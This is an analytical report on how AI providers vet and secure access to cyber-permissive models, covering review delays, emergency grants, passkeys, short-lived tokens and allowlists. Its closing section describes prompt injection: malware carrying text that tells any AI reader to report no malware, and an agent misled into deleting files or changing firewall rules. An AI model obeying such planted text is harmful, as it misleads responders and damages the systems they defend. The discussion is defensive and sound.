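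The biggest limitation of this kind of check is that it only covers actions that pass through the checking software. A tester can ask a model for an exploit, copy the answer and run it from her own laptop against any target. Scope documents are therefore much better at limiting what an agent does than what a person does with a written answer. This weakness is greatest for exploit development, the use for which proof of authority matters most.

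A countersignature from the client addresses a different problem, because it involves someone other than the applicant. The provider would again have to find the client's contact details independently. Some clients would object to telling an AI company when they plan to test their defences and which systems they are worried about. They could instead sign a cryptographic fingerprint of the scope document, which would confirm the agreement without revealing the addresses in it. But the provider would then have no list to check the agent's actions against, so clients would have to give up some privacy to get automatic enforcement.

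Random audits would take less work than checking every job. Suppose a provider asked for the client's written permission in 5% of jobs, chosen at random. If a firm ran 20 unauthorised jobs, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one would be audited, but if it ran only one, the chance would be 5%. Audits would therefore help catch firms that are habitually careless, but would rarely catch an attacker who only needs to get into one hospital. They would also miss any jobs the firm didn't disclose.

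The stronger checks seem justified when an agent will act on live systems. Firms usually plan penetration tests well ahead, so a signed scope and a day's wait for the client's countersignature would rarely delay them. For critical infrastructure, both the scope and the countersignature seem worth requiring. Attestation is easier to defend when a responder only wants to understand logs and malware she already has, because the model does not touch anyone else's machine. Requiring a countersignature from every affected company before she could read her own logs would slow her down and protect very few people.

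## Admitting responders quickly during an incident

Even if an access review takes only two days, an intruder could do most of the damage before it ends. In the incidents that the security company Sophos handled in 2024, the typical intruder took 11 hours from breaking in to attacking Active Directory, the system that controls user accounts on most company networks. Ransomware groups released 83% of their ransomware outside the victim's business hours.

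### Published review times

As of 2 December, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications for Defense Access, the tier that includes incident response, within two days. Its target for Red Team Access was two weeks, though it warned that high demand was lengthening those reviews. Specialized Access had no target. In October, Anthropic had aimed to answer every application within seven business days, so the target is now much shorter for responders and longer for penetration testers. Applicants whose review overruns are told only that they don't need to reapply or contact support.

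Access to the strongest models can take even longer. Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider get Mythos about five business days after approval, though they can presumably use Opus 5.5 in the meantime. An organisation that applies for Red Team Access and qualifies for Defense Access gets that lower tier while Anthropic finishes the review, so asking for exploit development should not delay incident response.

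OpenAI publishes no review time. Its troubleshooting page says that verification "may be quick" but that final timing depends on the wider review and on setting up the account, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, as it stood on 30 November, lists the steps for an organisation:

1. The organisation submits an intake form.
2. Persona emails the contact named on the form and asks for proof that the business is real.
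3. OpenAI carries out its own eligibility checks and announces a decision.
4. OpenAI sets up the access and sends the administrator a welcome email.
5. The administrator switches the access on, which takes effect after about 10 minutes for a workspace or 15 for an API project.

Only the last step has a stated duration. The second step could easily fail during a breach, because the firm may have shut down its email or the intruder may be reading it. A contact address outside the firm's mail system would avoid both problems, but it would be weaker evidence that the applicant works there.

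OpenAI says an individual applicant needs a physical security key before she can start the identity check, and that a passkey (a sign-in key) stored on her phone does not count. A responder who doesn't own a security key on Friday night has to find a shop that sells a compatible model. She also can't use an employer-managed account, so she would be putting the firm's evidence into a personal account.

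Neither company's published rules mention an emergency route for organisations under attack. OpenAI has moved quickly at least once. After attacks on American water systems, it says it offered the affected states and utilities Daybreak access, technical help and up to $1 million in API credits. So the company can make special arrangements, but a firm can't base its response plan on getting one.

### A breach discovered on Friday evening

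Suppose an engineering firm discovers a breach at 18:00 on a Friday. If it has no approval, its administrator submits an application by 20:00. The table shows how long after discovery the firm's responders could first use a model with relaxed safeguards, provided that Anthropic meets its target and an administrator who can be reached acts at once.

| Situation on Friday evening | Anthropic | OpenAI |
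|---|---|---|
| No approval | Hour 50 (Sunday, 20:00) if the two days include the weekend; hour 96 (Tuesday, 18:00) if they are business days | No published time |
| Approved but not switched on; administrator answers the phone | About hour 1 | About hour 1 |
| Approved but not switched on; administrator away until Monday, 09:00 | About hour 63 | About hour 63 |
| Approved and already in use | Within minutes | Within minutes |

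Under the October target, the unapproved firm might have waited until hour 264, the second Tuesday after the breach, for access. Even with access at hour 50, the responders would have done the most urgent work, such as deciding which machines to disconnect, without the model. They could then have used it mainly to reconstruct what happened.

In the third row, a firm approved months ago can't reach its administrator. If Anthropic's two days include the weekend, that firm gets access later than an unapproved firm whose administrator is available. This problem doesn't arise on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, where access turns on automatically. On Enterprise plans an administrator has to assign it to a role, and in Claude Console to a workspace, which stays inactive until it meets the tier's security rules. In an OpenAI API project, only an owner of the whole API organisation can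 enable access, not the project's owner. The simplest remedy is to give two people the necessary rights and make sure one is always on call.

Mistakes made in a hurry can also delay responders' access. Applicants to Anthropic cannot edit an application after submitting it, and anyone turned down has to wait seven days before reapplying. A firm's Claude and Claude Console accounts count as separate organisations, so approval for one doesn't carry over to the other.

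Access that worked before an incident may fail during it. Wherever organisations use Daybreak Red, OpenAI requires them to enforce single sign-on, in which one company system handles every login. If responders shut that system down to keep the intruder out, they may lock themselves out of the model too. By default, GPT-6 Cyber's API accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so a responder who switches to a clean laptop and her phone's connection would be blocked.

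A firm can find most of these problems with a drill. Once a quarter, outside office hours, a responder could sign in from a clean laptop and ask the model about a malware sample from an old incident. OpenAI recommends checking access on the exact project and model the team plans to use. Its sample test is a request for a working exploit for a known flaw, but malware analysis is closer to what a responder needs. OpenAI also warns that a refusal does not prove that access is missing, and the cause is much easier to find during a drill than during an incident.

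### Forged emergency requests

An emergency route would help the unapproved firm, but criminals have abused a similar route for obtaining user data. American law lets a technology company hand over a user's data without a court order if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. Police send emergency data requests under this exception, for example when they are looking for a kidnapped child.

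Criminals have sent these requests from government email accounts they had broken into. In March 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers posing as police in mid-2021. Discord confirmed a similar case to the journalist Brian Krebs. The company had checked that the request came from a genuine police account, and learned only later that somebody had taken it over.

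Criminals continued to send companies fake emergency requests, and in November 2024 the FBI warned companies about them after seeing more posts on criminal forums about emergency requests and stolen government logins. It said criminals use the urgency of these requests to make companies skip their usual analysis. It advised companies to look for altered signatures and logos, and to check that the laws cited were ones the supposed sender would use.

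Some companies now take requests through dedicated portals instead of ordinary email. Kodex, founded by former FBI agent Matt Donahue, runs one such portal and pools information from its customers about who is sending requests. Donahue told Krebs in November 2024 that Kodex had handled 1,597 emergency requests in the previous 12 months, and that 485 of them, about 30%, had failed a second round of checks. Some of these probably came from honest officers with faulty paperwork, so the share of forgeries may be much lower.

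Discord's check failed because it established where the message came from but not who was using the account. An AI provider would face the same problem with an urgent request from a hospital's real email address, since an intruder who has broken into the hospital's systems may also control its email. This is more likely during a security incident than at other times.

An emergency route for responders is easier to defend than the one police use to get data from companies, provided that the responders' access is narrow. A company cannot take back an address it has given to a stalker. A provider that admits the wrong person cannot take back the model's answers either, but it can watch how that person uses the access and cut it off after an hour.

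### Ways to get access sooner

The delays below are rough estimates, counted from the discovery of the breach. Only the first two options and the last exist today under the two companies' published rules.

| Option | Delay before first use | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before any incident | Minutes | Nobody has tested the access, or it has lapsed |
| Retained response firm that holds its own access | A few hours | Many clients call at once, or the firm's approval doesn't cover client work |
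| Vouching by a national response team or sector body | Several hours to two days | The body confirms the breach but doesn't know the applicant |
| Short emergency grant | One to three hours, if the provider has staff on call | An intruder applies in the victim's name |
| Local open-weight model, tested beforehand | Under an hour | The model is too weak or too slow for the evidence |

Approval in advance is the best option for any organisation with its own responders. Applying takes a few hours, and doing it before an incident gives the provider time to check the application properly. But an organisation can lose its approval. In a forum thread titled *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user says they had approved access for more than a month, then lost it because of a fault in OpenAI's verification process. The user reapplied, as OpenAI had asked, and was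 found ineligible. Support said it could not restore the earlier result. This is one person's report, and the second decision may have been correct, but a firm that relied only on that access would have had no alternative.

A retained firm suits organisations without responders of their own. Many such firms promise a first call within hours, and they can use their own accounts and equipment that the intruder has not touched. The client should check beforehand that the firm's access covers the work. Anthropic takes about a week to approve a managed service, so a firm that hasn't already applied can't get approval during the incident. Under OpenAI's onboarding guide, ordinary Daybreak access does not cover "externally offered security services", which is stricter than its main help page suggests. A response firm should therefore join the partner programme even if its clients never use the model.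 Partners may also have a stronger model than the client could get alone. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reports that the upper partner tier includes a more advanced cybersecurity model.

A retainer is less reliable when attacks come in waves, as they often do. If criminals exploit one flaw in a widely used product, hundreds of organisations may call the same few firms on the same weekend, and a small client could be near the end of the queue.

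### Vouching by a response team

National response teams could vouch for organisations that the provider doesn't know. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* already lists the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland among the company's users. In the United States, OpenAI has started a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information and supports incident response for thousands of public organisations, including utilities and public hospitals. The pilot is for training and hands-on help, but a body like MS-ISAC would be well placed to confirm that a member is under attack.

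In the European Union, the national response team will often know about the breach anyway. Under the NIS2 directive, many organisations in important sectors, including health care, must send the team or a national authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The recipient should reply within another 24 hours where possible. A hospital that reported immediately could therefore have someone to vouch for it on the first day, while one that took the full 24 hours to report might wait until the second.

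The team would have to name the hospital's responder and give the provider a way to reach her that doesn't depend on the hospital's email. Confirming the breach would not be enough, because the intruder knows about it too. The team should also give these details by phone or sign them cryptographically, since the forged data requests came from real government email accounts. Vouching would help a small private firm less if its sector has no such team, and it might favour organisations that already have good contacts with their government.

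An agency could also run the model on the victim's evidence, so the hospital would not need an account. It is unclear whether OpenAI would count this as the agency's internal work or as a service to an outsider, and it would help the agency to settle this before an emergency.

### A short emergency grant

An emergency grant would let the provider admit a responder first and complete the full review afterwards. A reasonable version might work like this:

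1. An administrator requests the grant and names the responders who need it. At the same time she submits an ordinary application.
2. A member of the provider's staff calls a contact whom the firm registered before the incident. If there is no such contact, the provider finds the firm's number in an independent source.
3. The provider opens one new project for the named responders. They can analyse logs and malware and write detection rules, but not develop exploits or point an agent at live systems.
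4. The grant expires automatically after four days. On a Friday evening, this covers Anthropic's two-day target even if it means business days.
5. A reviewer reads the session records within a week and asks for evidence that the incident happened, such as a notice to a regulator.

An intruder with an administrator's password could replace the stored call-back number with his own, so changes to the contact should take effect only after several days, with a notice sent to the old number. OpenAI already uses a similar delay for individuals. A user who has lost every sign-in method and starts account recovery with a saved recovery key must wait 48 hours to complete it. The wait gives the real owner time to notice an unauthorized attempt, but it would also keep a genuine responder out for the whole weekend.

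A simple calculation shows what the call is worth. Let *f* be the share of emergency requests that come from impostors, *c* the share of impostors the call catches, and *h* the share of honest applicants who pass it. Then

share of grants that go to impostors = *f*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)*h*].

If 30% of requests were false, as in the most pessimistic reading of Kodex's figures, and the call caught 90% of impostors while letting 95% of honest applicants through, about 4% of grants would go to impostors. Without the call, that share would be 30%. Nobody has measured these rates for AI providers, and the call would catch far fewer impostors if an intruder had already taken over the firm's phone system.

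The harm from the remaining 4% depends on what the grant unlocks. In OpenAI's own test, Daybreak Blue barely increased how often GPT-5.6 Sol completed advanced attack requests, so an impostor with an emergency grant at that level would get very little extra help with such attacks. He might still use it to study how defenders would analyse his malware, which is a real danger but a much smaller one than a new exploit. On this evidence, a fast route into the lowest tier seems well worth offering. The same reasoning doesn't support fast access to exploit development, because responders rarely need it on the first night and a wrongful grant could do serious harm within hours.

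The main cost to the provider would be staffing a phone line around the clock. The provider would also have to expect impostors who are rejected through the ordinary route to try the emergency one.

### Running a model locally

In his SANS article, Rob T. Lee advises firms to have a tested model as their fallback rather than wait for providers to grant exceptions. This advice is hard to dispute for a firm making plans today, because neither company has published an exception process. A local model also needs no approval that could be withdrawn during the incident. It may be the only choice in regions where Daybreak is not available.

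Confidentiality is often a stronger reason. Logs from a breach can contain working passwords, customers' personal data and details of weaknesses that the firm hasn't fixed. Stolen passwords are less of a concern, because the firm has to change them anyway. Anthropic requires participants in its programme to let it retain data unless they have an exemption, and OpenAI arranges zero data retention separately from Daybreak. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company can either remove them from the logs, which takes time, or analyse the logs on its own machines.

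These points come from *When Frontier Models Say No* by DeGrazia, a forensics instructor who teaches a course on local models and so has an interest in their use. She adds that commercial providers set rate limits for average users, while investigators often need to process huge volumes of data. But she does not recommend using only local models, and says many workflows can move easily between local and commercial ones.

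A hosted model is the better choice if the firm lacks suitable hardware, or if the local model isn't good enough to make sense of unfamiliar malware. Large open-weight models need servers that few hospitals own. Renting a server in the firm's own cloud account is a compromise, as long as the intruder hasn't reached that account. Setting this up during an incident is slow. Switching to a local model delayed Hugging Face's response, according to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, although the analysis then went quickly.

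The local model also needs protection from the intruder. Security Arsenal warns that Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, has no authentication on its API by default, and that some configurations let other machines on the network connect to it. During a breach, the intruder may control one of those machines and could then read the evidence or disrupt the analysis. The model should run on a separate network that only the responders can reach.

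### Testing the local model in advance

General benchmark scores say little about how a model will handle a firm's own logs. Aguilar (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as a Bridge Between Cyber Threats and Business Risk*, offers a useful pattern. He gave a local open-weight model a set of real incident reports and tried five prompting strategies. An AI grader and an independent human analyst then scored the results against a written rubric. His subject was explaining threats to executives, but a response team could test log analysis in the same way:

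- **Use an incident with known answers.** The team takes the logs from an old breach and writes about 30 questions, such as which account the intruder used first and which machines he reached.
- **Plant false evidence.** The attacking models at Hugging Face left behind invented artefacts, and Lee expects responders to see more of them. Some test logs should therefore contain misleading traces, along with text that tells the model to ignore part of the evidence.
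- **Have a person grade the answers.** The grader should mark a confident false statement as worse than an admission that the logs don't show the answer, because responders may act on it.
- **Measure the speed.** If each of 17,613 recorded actions took up 500 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), the log would come to about 8.8 million tokens. A machine that reads 2,000 tokens a second would need about 73 minutes to get through it, but one that reads 200 would need 12 hours.

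The grades should be recorded separately for each kind of question, because the results can be very uneven. In an early test of small local models on incident-response tasks, Webb gave Llama 2 one B, two C-minuses and two Fs. An average would have hidden the tasks the model failed. Current models are far better, so these grades are out of date.

Thirty questions give only a rough measure. A model that answers 27 correctly scores 90%, but its true accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be between about 74% and 97%. The test is enough to reject a bad model, but probably not to choose between two good ones. The team should repeat it whenever the model or hardware changes, and keep a copy of the weights on a disk they can reach when the rest of the network is down.

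## Securing the approved account

Approving a responder in advance spares her most of these delays, but it also makes her account worth stealing for months before an incident. Someone who signs in as her bypasses the identity check and any questions about the work.

A thief can get into an approved account by signing in through a browser or an app, as a person would, or by using the secret string that software sends with every request to the API. Protecting one route does little good if the other stays weak.

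### How a passkey defeats a fake site

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password. When the responder registers one with a site, her phone, laptop or security key creates the pair, keeps the private key and sends the site the public key. Only the private key can produce a signature that matches the public one. Each sign-in then takes five steps:

1. The site sends a random number, called a challenge, which it will accept only once.
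2. The browser passes on the challenge, along with the web address it is actually connected to.
3. The device looks for a passkey registered for that address. If it finds one, it asks the responder to approve the sign-in with a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint.
4. The device signs the challenge and the address with the private key.
5. The site checks the signature against the public key, and checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and the address is its own.

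A phisher might lure a defender to a copy of the sign-in page at an address that differs by one letter. His page can fetch a genuine challenge from the real site and pass it to her browser. But the browser reports the fake address, so her device finds no matching passkey and signs nothing. If a faulty device signed anyway, the signature would cover the wrong address and the real site would reject it. This protects her even if she misses the wrong letter because she is tired and in a hurry, as she probably is during an incident.

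A password and a texted code aren't tied to the site in this way. She types her password into the fake page, which forwards it to the real site. The real site texts her a code, she types that in too, and the phisher forwards it before it expires. The real site has received the correct password and code, so it lets him in. Codes from an authenticator app have the same weakness.

In a phishing campaign in the summer of 2022, attackers sent employees of several technology companies text messages that linked to fake login pages. Some staff at the communications company Twilio entered their details, and the attackers got into customer data. Three employees of the internet company Cloudflare also entered their passwords, but the attackers could not sign in because Cloudflare required hardware security keys.

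Phishing-resistant authentication uses a cryptographic key bound to the genuine site, so a fake site obtains nothing it can reuse. Passkeys are the most common form, but they provide this protection only if the account has no weaker sign-in method. If the account still accepts a password and a texted code, an attacker can use a fake site to tell the user that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password and code instead.

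### Synced and hardware-backed passkeys

Apple, Google and many password managers copy passkeys to a user's other devices in encrypted form. With these synced passkeys, someone who loses her phone still has the passkey on her laptop. But a thief who takes over the syncing account and passes its security checks can put the passkey on his own device. A hardware-backed passkey stays inside a physical key that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone, and nobody can copy it off.

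Synced passkeys and hardware keys both protect against fake login pages, but hardware keys also protect against copying. NIST's authentication guidelines make the same distinction, allowing synced passkeys at the middle of three assurance levels but not at the highest.

It is hard to say how much this extra protection matters in practice, since there is little public evidence of attackers stealing synced passkeys. In the nearest case, in August 2023, an intruder took over the Google account of an employee at the software company Retool and found the employee's one-time codes there, because Google's authenticator app had synced them. Synced passkeys are better protected than those codes were, but syncing still makes one account depend on the security of another.

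The better argument for requiring hardware keys may be that they hinder the resale of approved accounts. According to an article published by the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the passkey standards, a credential nobody can copy makes an approved account harder and more expensive to sell. A member selling access could share a synced passkey with several buyers in minutes, but would have to mail a hardware key to one of them. The member could also sign in and register a buyer's key, so the requirement slows resale but doesn't prevent it.

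### OpenAI's rule for individuals

OpenAI tightened its account security rule twice in 2026. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 30 April, announced a setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or security keys and turns off account recovery by email and text message. The setting was optional for most ChatGPT users, but from 1 June it was mandatory for individual members of the cyber programme who used its most capable and permissive models. Software passkeys met the requirement.

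Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, reported on 13 July that members would need a hardware-backed passkey by 1 September or go back to default model access. Yubico (2026), which makes security keys and sells OpenAI's users a discounted pair, announced on 1 September that the requirement had taken effect. OpenAI had given the same date on its help page in August, but in November it gave the deadline for existing members as 1 October, without explaining the extra month. The requirement may have applied to new members first, or too few existing members may have been ready.

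According to OpenAI, a security key must have current certification under FIDO2, the standard for such keys, and its private keys must not be exportable. It must also send a signed statement of its model when the user registers it, and the browser may ask her permission to share that statement. Any brand that meets these conditions is acceptable, but two TrustKey models, the T110 and T120, are currently ineligible, so a responder should look up the exact model before buying.

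The account needs two sign-in methods, but only one has to be a hardware key. The other can be a passkey on a phone. If that passkey is synced and is enough to reach the relaxed safeguards, a thief could get in by compromising the account that syncs it, without needing the hardware key. OpenAI may have closed this gap, because members must separately choose which of their hardware keys to "use for Daybreak". But OpenAI doesn't explain whether Daybreak then refuses a session that began with the phone's passkey. A member can avoid this risk by registering two hardware keys and no other passkey.

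### Organisations and single sign-on

OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* says that the setting isn't available for accounts an enterprise manages, so organisations needed an alternative. The April rule let them attest that their single sign-on included phishing-resistant authentication.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still requires this attestation. As of 30 November, OpenAI's onboarding guide required single sign-on for Daybreak Red but did not mention phishing resistance, and single sign-on can still rely on passwords and texted codes. The guide set no sign-in requirement for Daybreak Blue, so a researcher working from home had to meet a stricter published rule than an employee of a hospital with organisational access. OpenAI may ask about sign-in during its eligibility checks, and large companies often have good protection already. Still, OpenAI could easily state the April condition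 in the guide.

With single sign-on, a company can disable one account when a tester leaves and end her access to everything, including the model. It can also require hardware keys for the few people with a grant and let everyone else use a simpler login method.

Phishing-resistant logins move the weak point to the company's help desk, which has to replace lost keys. They offer little protection if an attacker can get a new key registered with a phone call. The consumer goods company Clorox alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that its contractor's help desk had given login credentials to a caller without checking who he was, and that this led to a damaging cyberattack in August 2023. For people with a grant, the help desk could call back on a known number and get a manager to confirm the request.

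### Losing a key during an incident

Under OpenAI's design for individuals, support staff cannot reset a password, add or remove a sign-in method, or turn the setting off to restore access. A fraudster therefore cannot get into an account by deceiving a support agent. However, a responder who has lost all her sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose the account permanently. A more likely problem is the 48-hour wait after entering a recovery key, which could keep her out during the most critical hours of an incident.

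Losing only the hardware key is less serious, because she may still be able to sign in to ChatGPT with her phone's passkey. She would then want to remove the lost key from the account in case somebody finds it. If that leaves no qualifying hardware key, she can lose her Daybreak approval. She would have to fix the setup and repeat the identity check, with no guarantee of approval. A responder who expects to use the account in an emergency should treat a second hardware key as necessary, although OpenAI treats it as optional.

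A few precautions cover most of this:

- She should keep the second key in a different building from the first.
- She should store the recovery keys on paper or in some other place that doesn't depend on her employer's network. Each one works only once, and replacing the set cancels the old ones.
- She should enrol well before any incident, because enrolment signs her out of all her devices.
- The team should have a second approved person, with separate keys.

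Advanced Account Security also shortens sessions, the time a device stays signed in. A thief who copies a session has less time to use it, but the responder has to touch her security key more often during a long shift. OpenAI does not publish the session length, so it is hard to judge how much this helps. Users also get an email about each login and can close sessions they don't recognise. The alerts work best if they go to an inbox the intruder cannot read.

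### API keys and short-lived tokens

A script that runs unattended has no one to touch a security key, so most software instead uses a static API key, a long-lived secret string that lets whoever holds it send requests to a model. Developers often leave these strings in code, logs or configuration files by mistake. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted about 23.8 million newly leaked secrets in public code on GitHub in 2024. It also found that 70% of the secrets it had detected in 2022 still worked.

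Workload identity federation replaces static keys with short-lived tokens issued to software whose identity another system vouches for. Suppose the hospital runs its log analysis on a cloud server. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes an exchange that would work like this:

1. Beforehand, an administrator tells Anthropic which identity provider to trust, in this case the cloud company. She writes a rule that links the server's identity to a service account, which is a named account for software.
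2. The server asks the cloud company for an identity token, a short signed statement of which server it is.
3. The server sends the identity token to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic checks the signature using the cloud company's public keys, and checks the details against the rule.
5. Anthropic returns an access token, which the server attaches to its requests. It repeats the exchange before the token expires.

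The hospital never stores a permanent Anthropic secret that could leak. Each program can also have its own service account, so the audit log records which program made each request, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes essentially the same exchange for its API, and a beta version for its Codex coding tool.

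The lifetime of an access token depends on settings at both ends. At Anthropic,

token lifetime = the smaller of (lifetime set in the rule) and (2 × time left on the identity token), but at least 60 seconds.

The rule can set an access token's lifetime anywhere from 60 seconds to 24 hours. The default is one hour, though Anthropic's guided setup suggests ten minutes. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* sets a maximum of one hour, and the access token never outlasts the identity token exchanged for it.

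These lifetimes can be compared with that of a key that expires after seven days. If a thief copies a credential at a random moment in its life, on average half its lifetime is left.

| Credential | Average time a thief can use it | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| API key that expires after seven days | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic access token at the 24-hour maximum | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Anthropic access token at the default, or OpenAI's at its maximum | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
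| Anthropic access token from the guided setup | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

Replacing a week-long token with an hour-long one cuts the average time a thief can use a stolen token from 3.5 days to 30 minutes, assuming nobody notices the theft and revokes it first. The longer period is enough to plan and carry out an attack, but in 30 minutes a thief could get some answers and would struggle to do much more with an unfamiliar account.

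The calculation also holds only if the thief copies the credential once and leaves. An intruder who stays on the server can copy each new seven-day key as it arrives, or request a new identity token from the cloud company at any time. Short lifetimes therefore work well against a secret that leaks into a code repository but offer little protection when an intruder controls the machine. Anthropic warns that federation is only as strong as the identity provider behind it.

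A thief could also steal the identity token and try to exchange it. By default, Anthropic accepts each identity token only once if it carries a unique identifier, so a stolen copy stops working once the server has used the original. If the thief uses the token first, the server's exchange fails, and the administrator can see the reason in the Console. Administrators can turn this check off for software that reuses its tokens, but Anthropic recommends doing so only as a last resort.

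Administrators can easily make two new mistakes with federation. One is writing a rule that is too broad. For example, if a rule accepts any program run from the hospital's code repository when only the main branch needs access, anybody who can add a branch could obtain a token. The other is leaving an old API key in place. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* warned that Anthropic's software silently uses a leftover key instead of federation, so a team could believe it had moved to short-lived tokens while still depending on the static key. Deleting the key after the move prevents this.

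### Address allowlists

An address allowlist makes a stolen API key or token much less useful. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* explains that the API rejects requests from any network address the customer hasn't listed, even if they carry a valid key. A thief who finds the hospital's key in a public repository would have to send requests through the hospital's network. OpenAI applies the same list to access tokens issued through federation.

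The allowlist covers only API requests, not sign-in or OpenAI's management website. A thief who takes over an administrator's browser session could therefore add his own address to the allowlist. The allowlist presumably also doesn't cover people who use GPT-6 Cyber in Codex by signing in with ChatGPT.

Customers can also weaken the list by accident. If a project has its own list, OpenAI ignores the organisation's list for that project, so the project could be open to a much wider range of addresses than the organisation's list allows. The list can hold up to 50 addresses or ranges. A range that belongs to a shared office network or a popular VPN lets in many people who don't need access.

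Responders who move to a backup connection are locked out until an administrator adds its address to the allowlist. The change can take up to 15 minutes, which is tolerable if an administrator is available. Adding the address beforehand avoids the wait but gives an intruder one more address to use.

### Requirements by tier

Providers can enforce some of these controls themselves but rely on the customer's word for others. The following table gives Anthropic's requirements as of 2 December 2026, before a change to Defense Access due on 15 December.

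| Control | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access | Attested or enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication (sign-in with more than a password) | Any kind; phishing-resistant from 15 December | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant | Attested |
| API keys in Claude Console | Must expire within seven days; not allowed from 15 December | Not allowed | Not allowed | Enforced |
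| Accounts on the company's email domain | Not required | Required | Required | Attested |
| Devices the organisation controls | Not required | Required | Required, with central management and malware protection | Attested |
| Outbound network controls (limits on where machines can connect) | Not required | Required | Required | Attested |
| Background checks | Not required | Required | Required | Attested |
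| Single sign-on | Not required | Not required | Required | Attested |

Anthropic's instructions conflict on API keys. Applicants for the two upper tiers attest that they replace keys at least every seven days, but a workspace stays inactive in Claude Console until they turn keys off altogether. The attestation may be meant for keys outside the approved workspaces or left over from an earlier version.

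The December change matters most for responders, who are in the Defense Access tier. Until then, a texted code satisfies the rule, so the phisher's relay attack would still work against an approved account. Afterwards, a hospital's workspace will no longer qualify if its log analysis still relies on a seven-day key. Anthropic wrote the security requirements for organisations and doesn't explain how they apply to an individual researcher.

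OpenAI's controls below come from its April announcement and its help pages of late November.

| Control | Where it applies | Attested or enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Account Security with a hardware key | Individuals with Daybreak Blue | Enforced |
| Phishing-resistant single sign-on | Organisations, as the alternative in the April rule | Attested |
| Single sign-on for all users | Daybreak Red, including GPT-6 Cyber | Required; OpenAI doesn't explain how it checks |
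| Address allowlist | GPT-6 Cyber through the API, by default | Enforced |
| Private Safety Processing | Generally, GPT-6 Cyber API projects with zero data retention | Required setup |

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to detect risks that appear only across several interactions while maintaining zero data retention. Private Safety Processing helps OpenAI monitor use but does not prevent unauthorised access to an account. OpenAI gives an approved organisation access to GPT-6 Cyber only after verifying its "required security setup", which suggests that someone checks at least part of this list.

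Enforcement is more reliable than attestation even when every customer is honest. A security manager may sign an attestation believing that all her testers use hardware keys, when a contractor who was set up in a hurry still logs in with a password and a texted code. An automatic check by the provider would catch this. Anthropic could probably enforce more than it does, since it can see which email domain an account uses and whether the organisation has turned on single sign-on. It can't directly see whether a tester's laptop has malware protection or whether anyone ran a background check, so attestation may be the best it can get for those without an outside audit.

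### Threats that remain

Even when all these controls work as designed, three threats remain: a session stolen from an infected device, a dishonest insider, and an agent misled by hostile text in the evidence it reads. What an intruder could do after getting in is a separate question. The ratings below are judgements.

| Control | Session taken from an infected device | Dishonest insider | Misled agent |
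|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey or hardware key | Doesn't stop it, because the user has already signed in | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Shorter sessions | Limit the time, but don't prevent the theft | Don't stop it | Don't stop it |
| Single sign-on | Helps the company end the session once it knows | Removes people who have left, but not current staff | Doesn't stop it |
| Short-lived keys and tokens | Limit the use of a copy, but not an intruder who stays on the machine | Don't stop it | Don't stop it |
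| Address allowlist | Blocks API use from elsewhere, but not through the infected machine | Blocks API use from home, but not from the office | Doesn't stop it |
| Company-domain accounts | Don't stop it | Make former staff easier to remove, but don't stop current staff | Don't stop it |
| Controlled devices with malware protection | Make infection less likely, but miss some malware | Don't stop it | Don't stop it |
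| Outbound network controls | May stop malware sending the session out | Block some ways of copying data out, but not a photo of the screen | Limit where the agent can connect, but not what it does inside those limits |
| Background checks | Don't stop it | Miss anyone without a record | Don't stop it |

A stolen session is probably the most likely of the three. After a user signs in, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that it accepts in place of a new sign-in. In December 2022, malware on an engineer's laptop at CircleCI, a company that runs software builds for developers, stole a session that had already passed single sign-on and two-factor authentication. The attacker used it from another location to get into production systems. CircleCI said its antivirus software had not detected the malware, so even the device controls in Anthropic's top tier might have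 failed. Tying the session to a key inside the device would make a copied cookie useless elsewhere, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists this as a requirement. OpenAI's access tokens for software have the same weakness, because they work for whoever holds them. Even when a customer uses certificates to obtain tokens, OpenAI doesn't bind each token to a particular certificate.

An insider can misuse an approved account without stealing anyone's credentials. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customer data that the staff could access for their jobs. A bribed penetration tester would likewise sign in with his own hardware key from a company laptop at a listed address. The organisation can require a second person to approve the riskiest work, but it has to rely on monitoring for the rest.

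Account security protects least against a misled agent, because the person who started the agent is who she claims to be. An attacker can plant instructions in a log entry, a file name or the malware itself, hoping that a model will follow them. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a malware sample containing text instructing any AI model that read it to report that it had found no malware. The text did not work on the models Check Point tried, but the attempt shows that malware writers are thinking about this kind of attack. A misled agent with permission to delete files or change firewall rules could do more harm than giving a wrong report, because it could use the responder's own access to make those changes.

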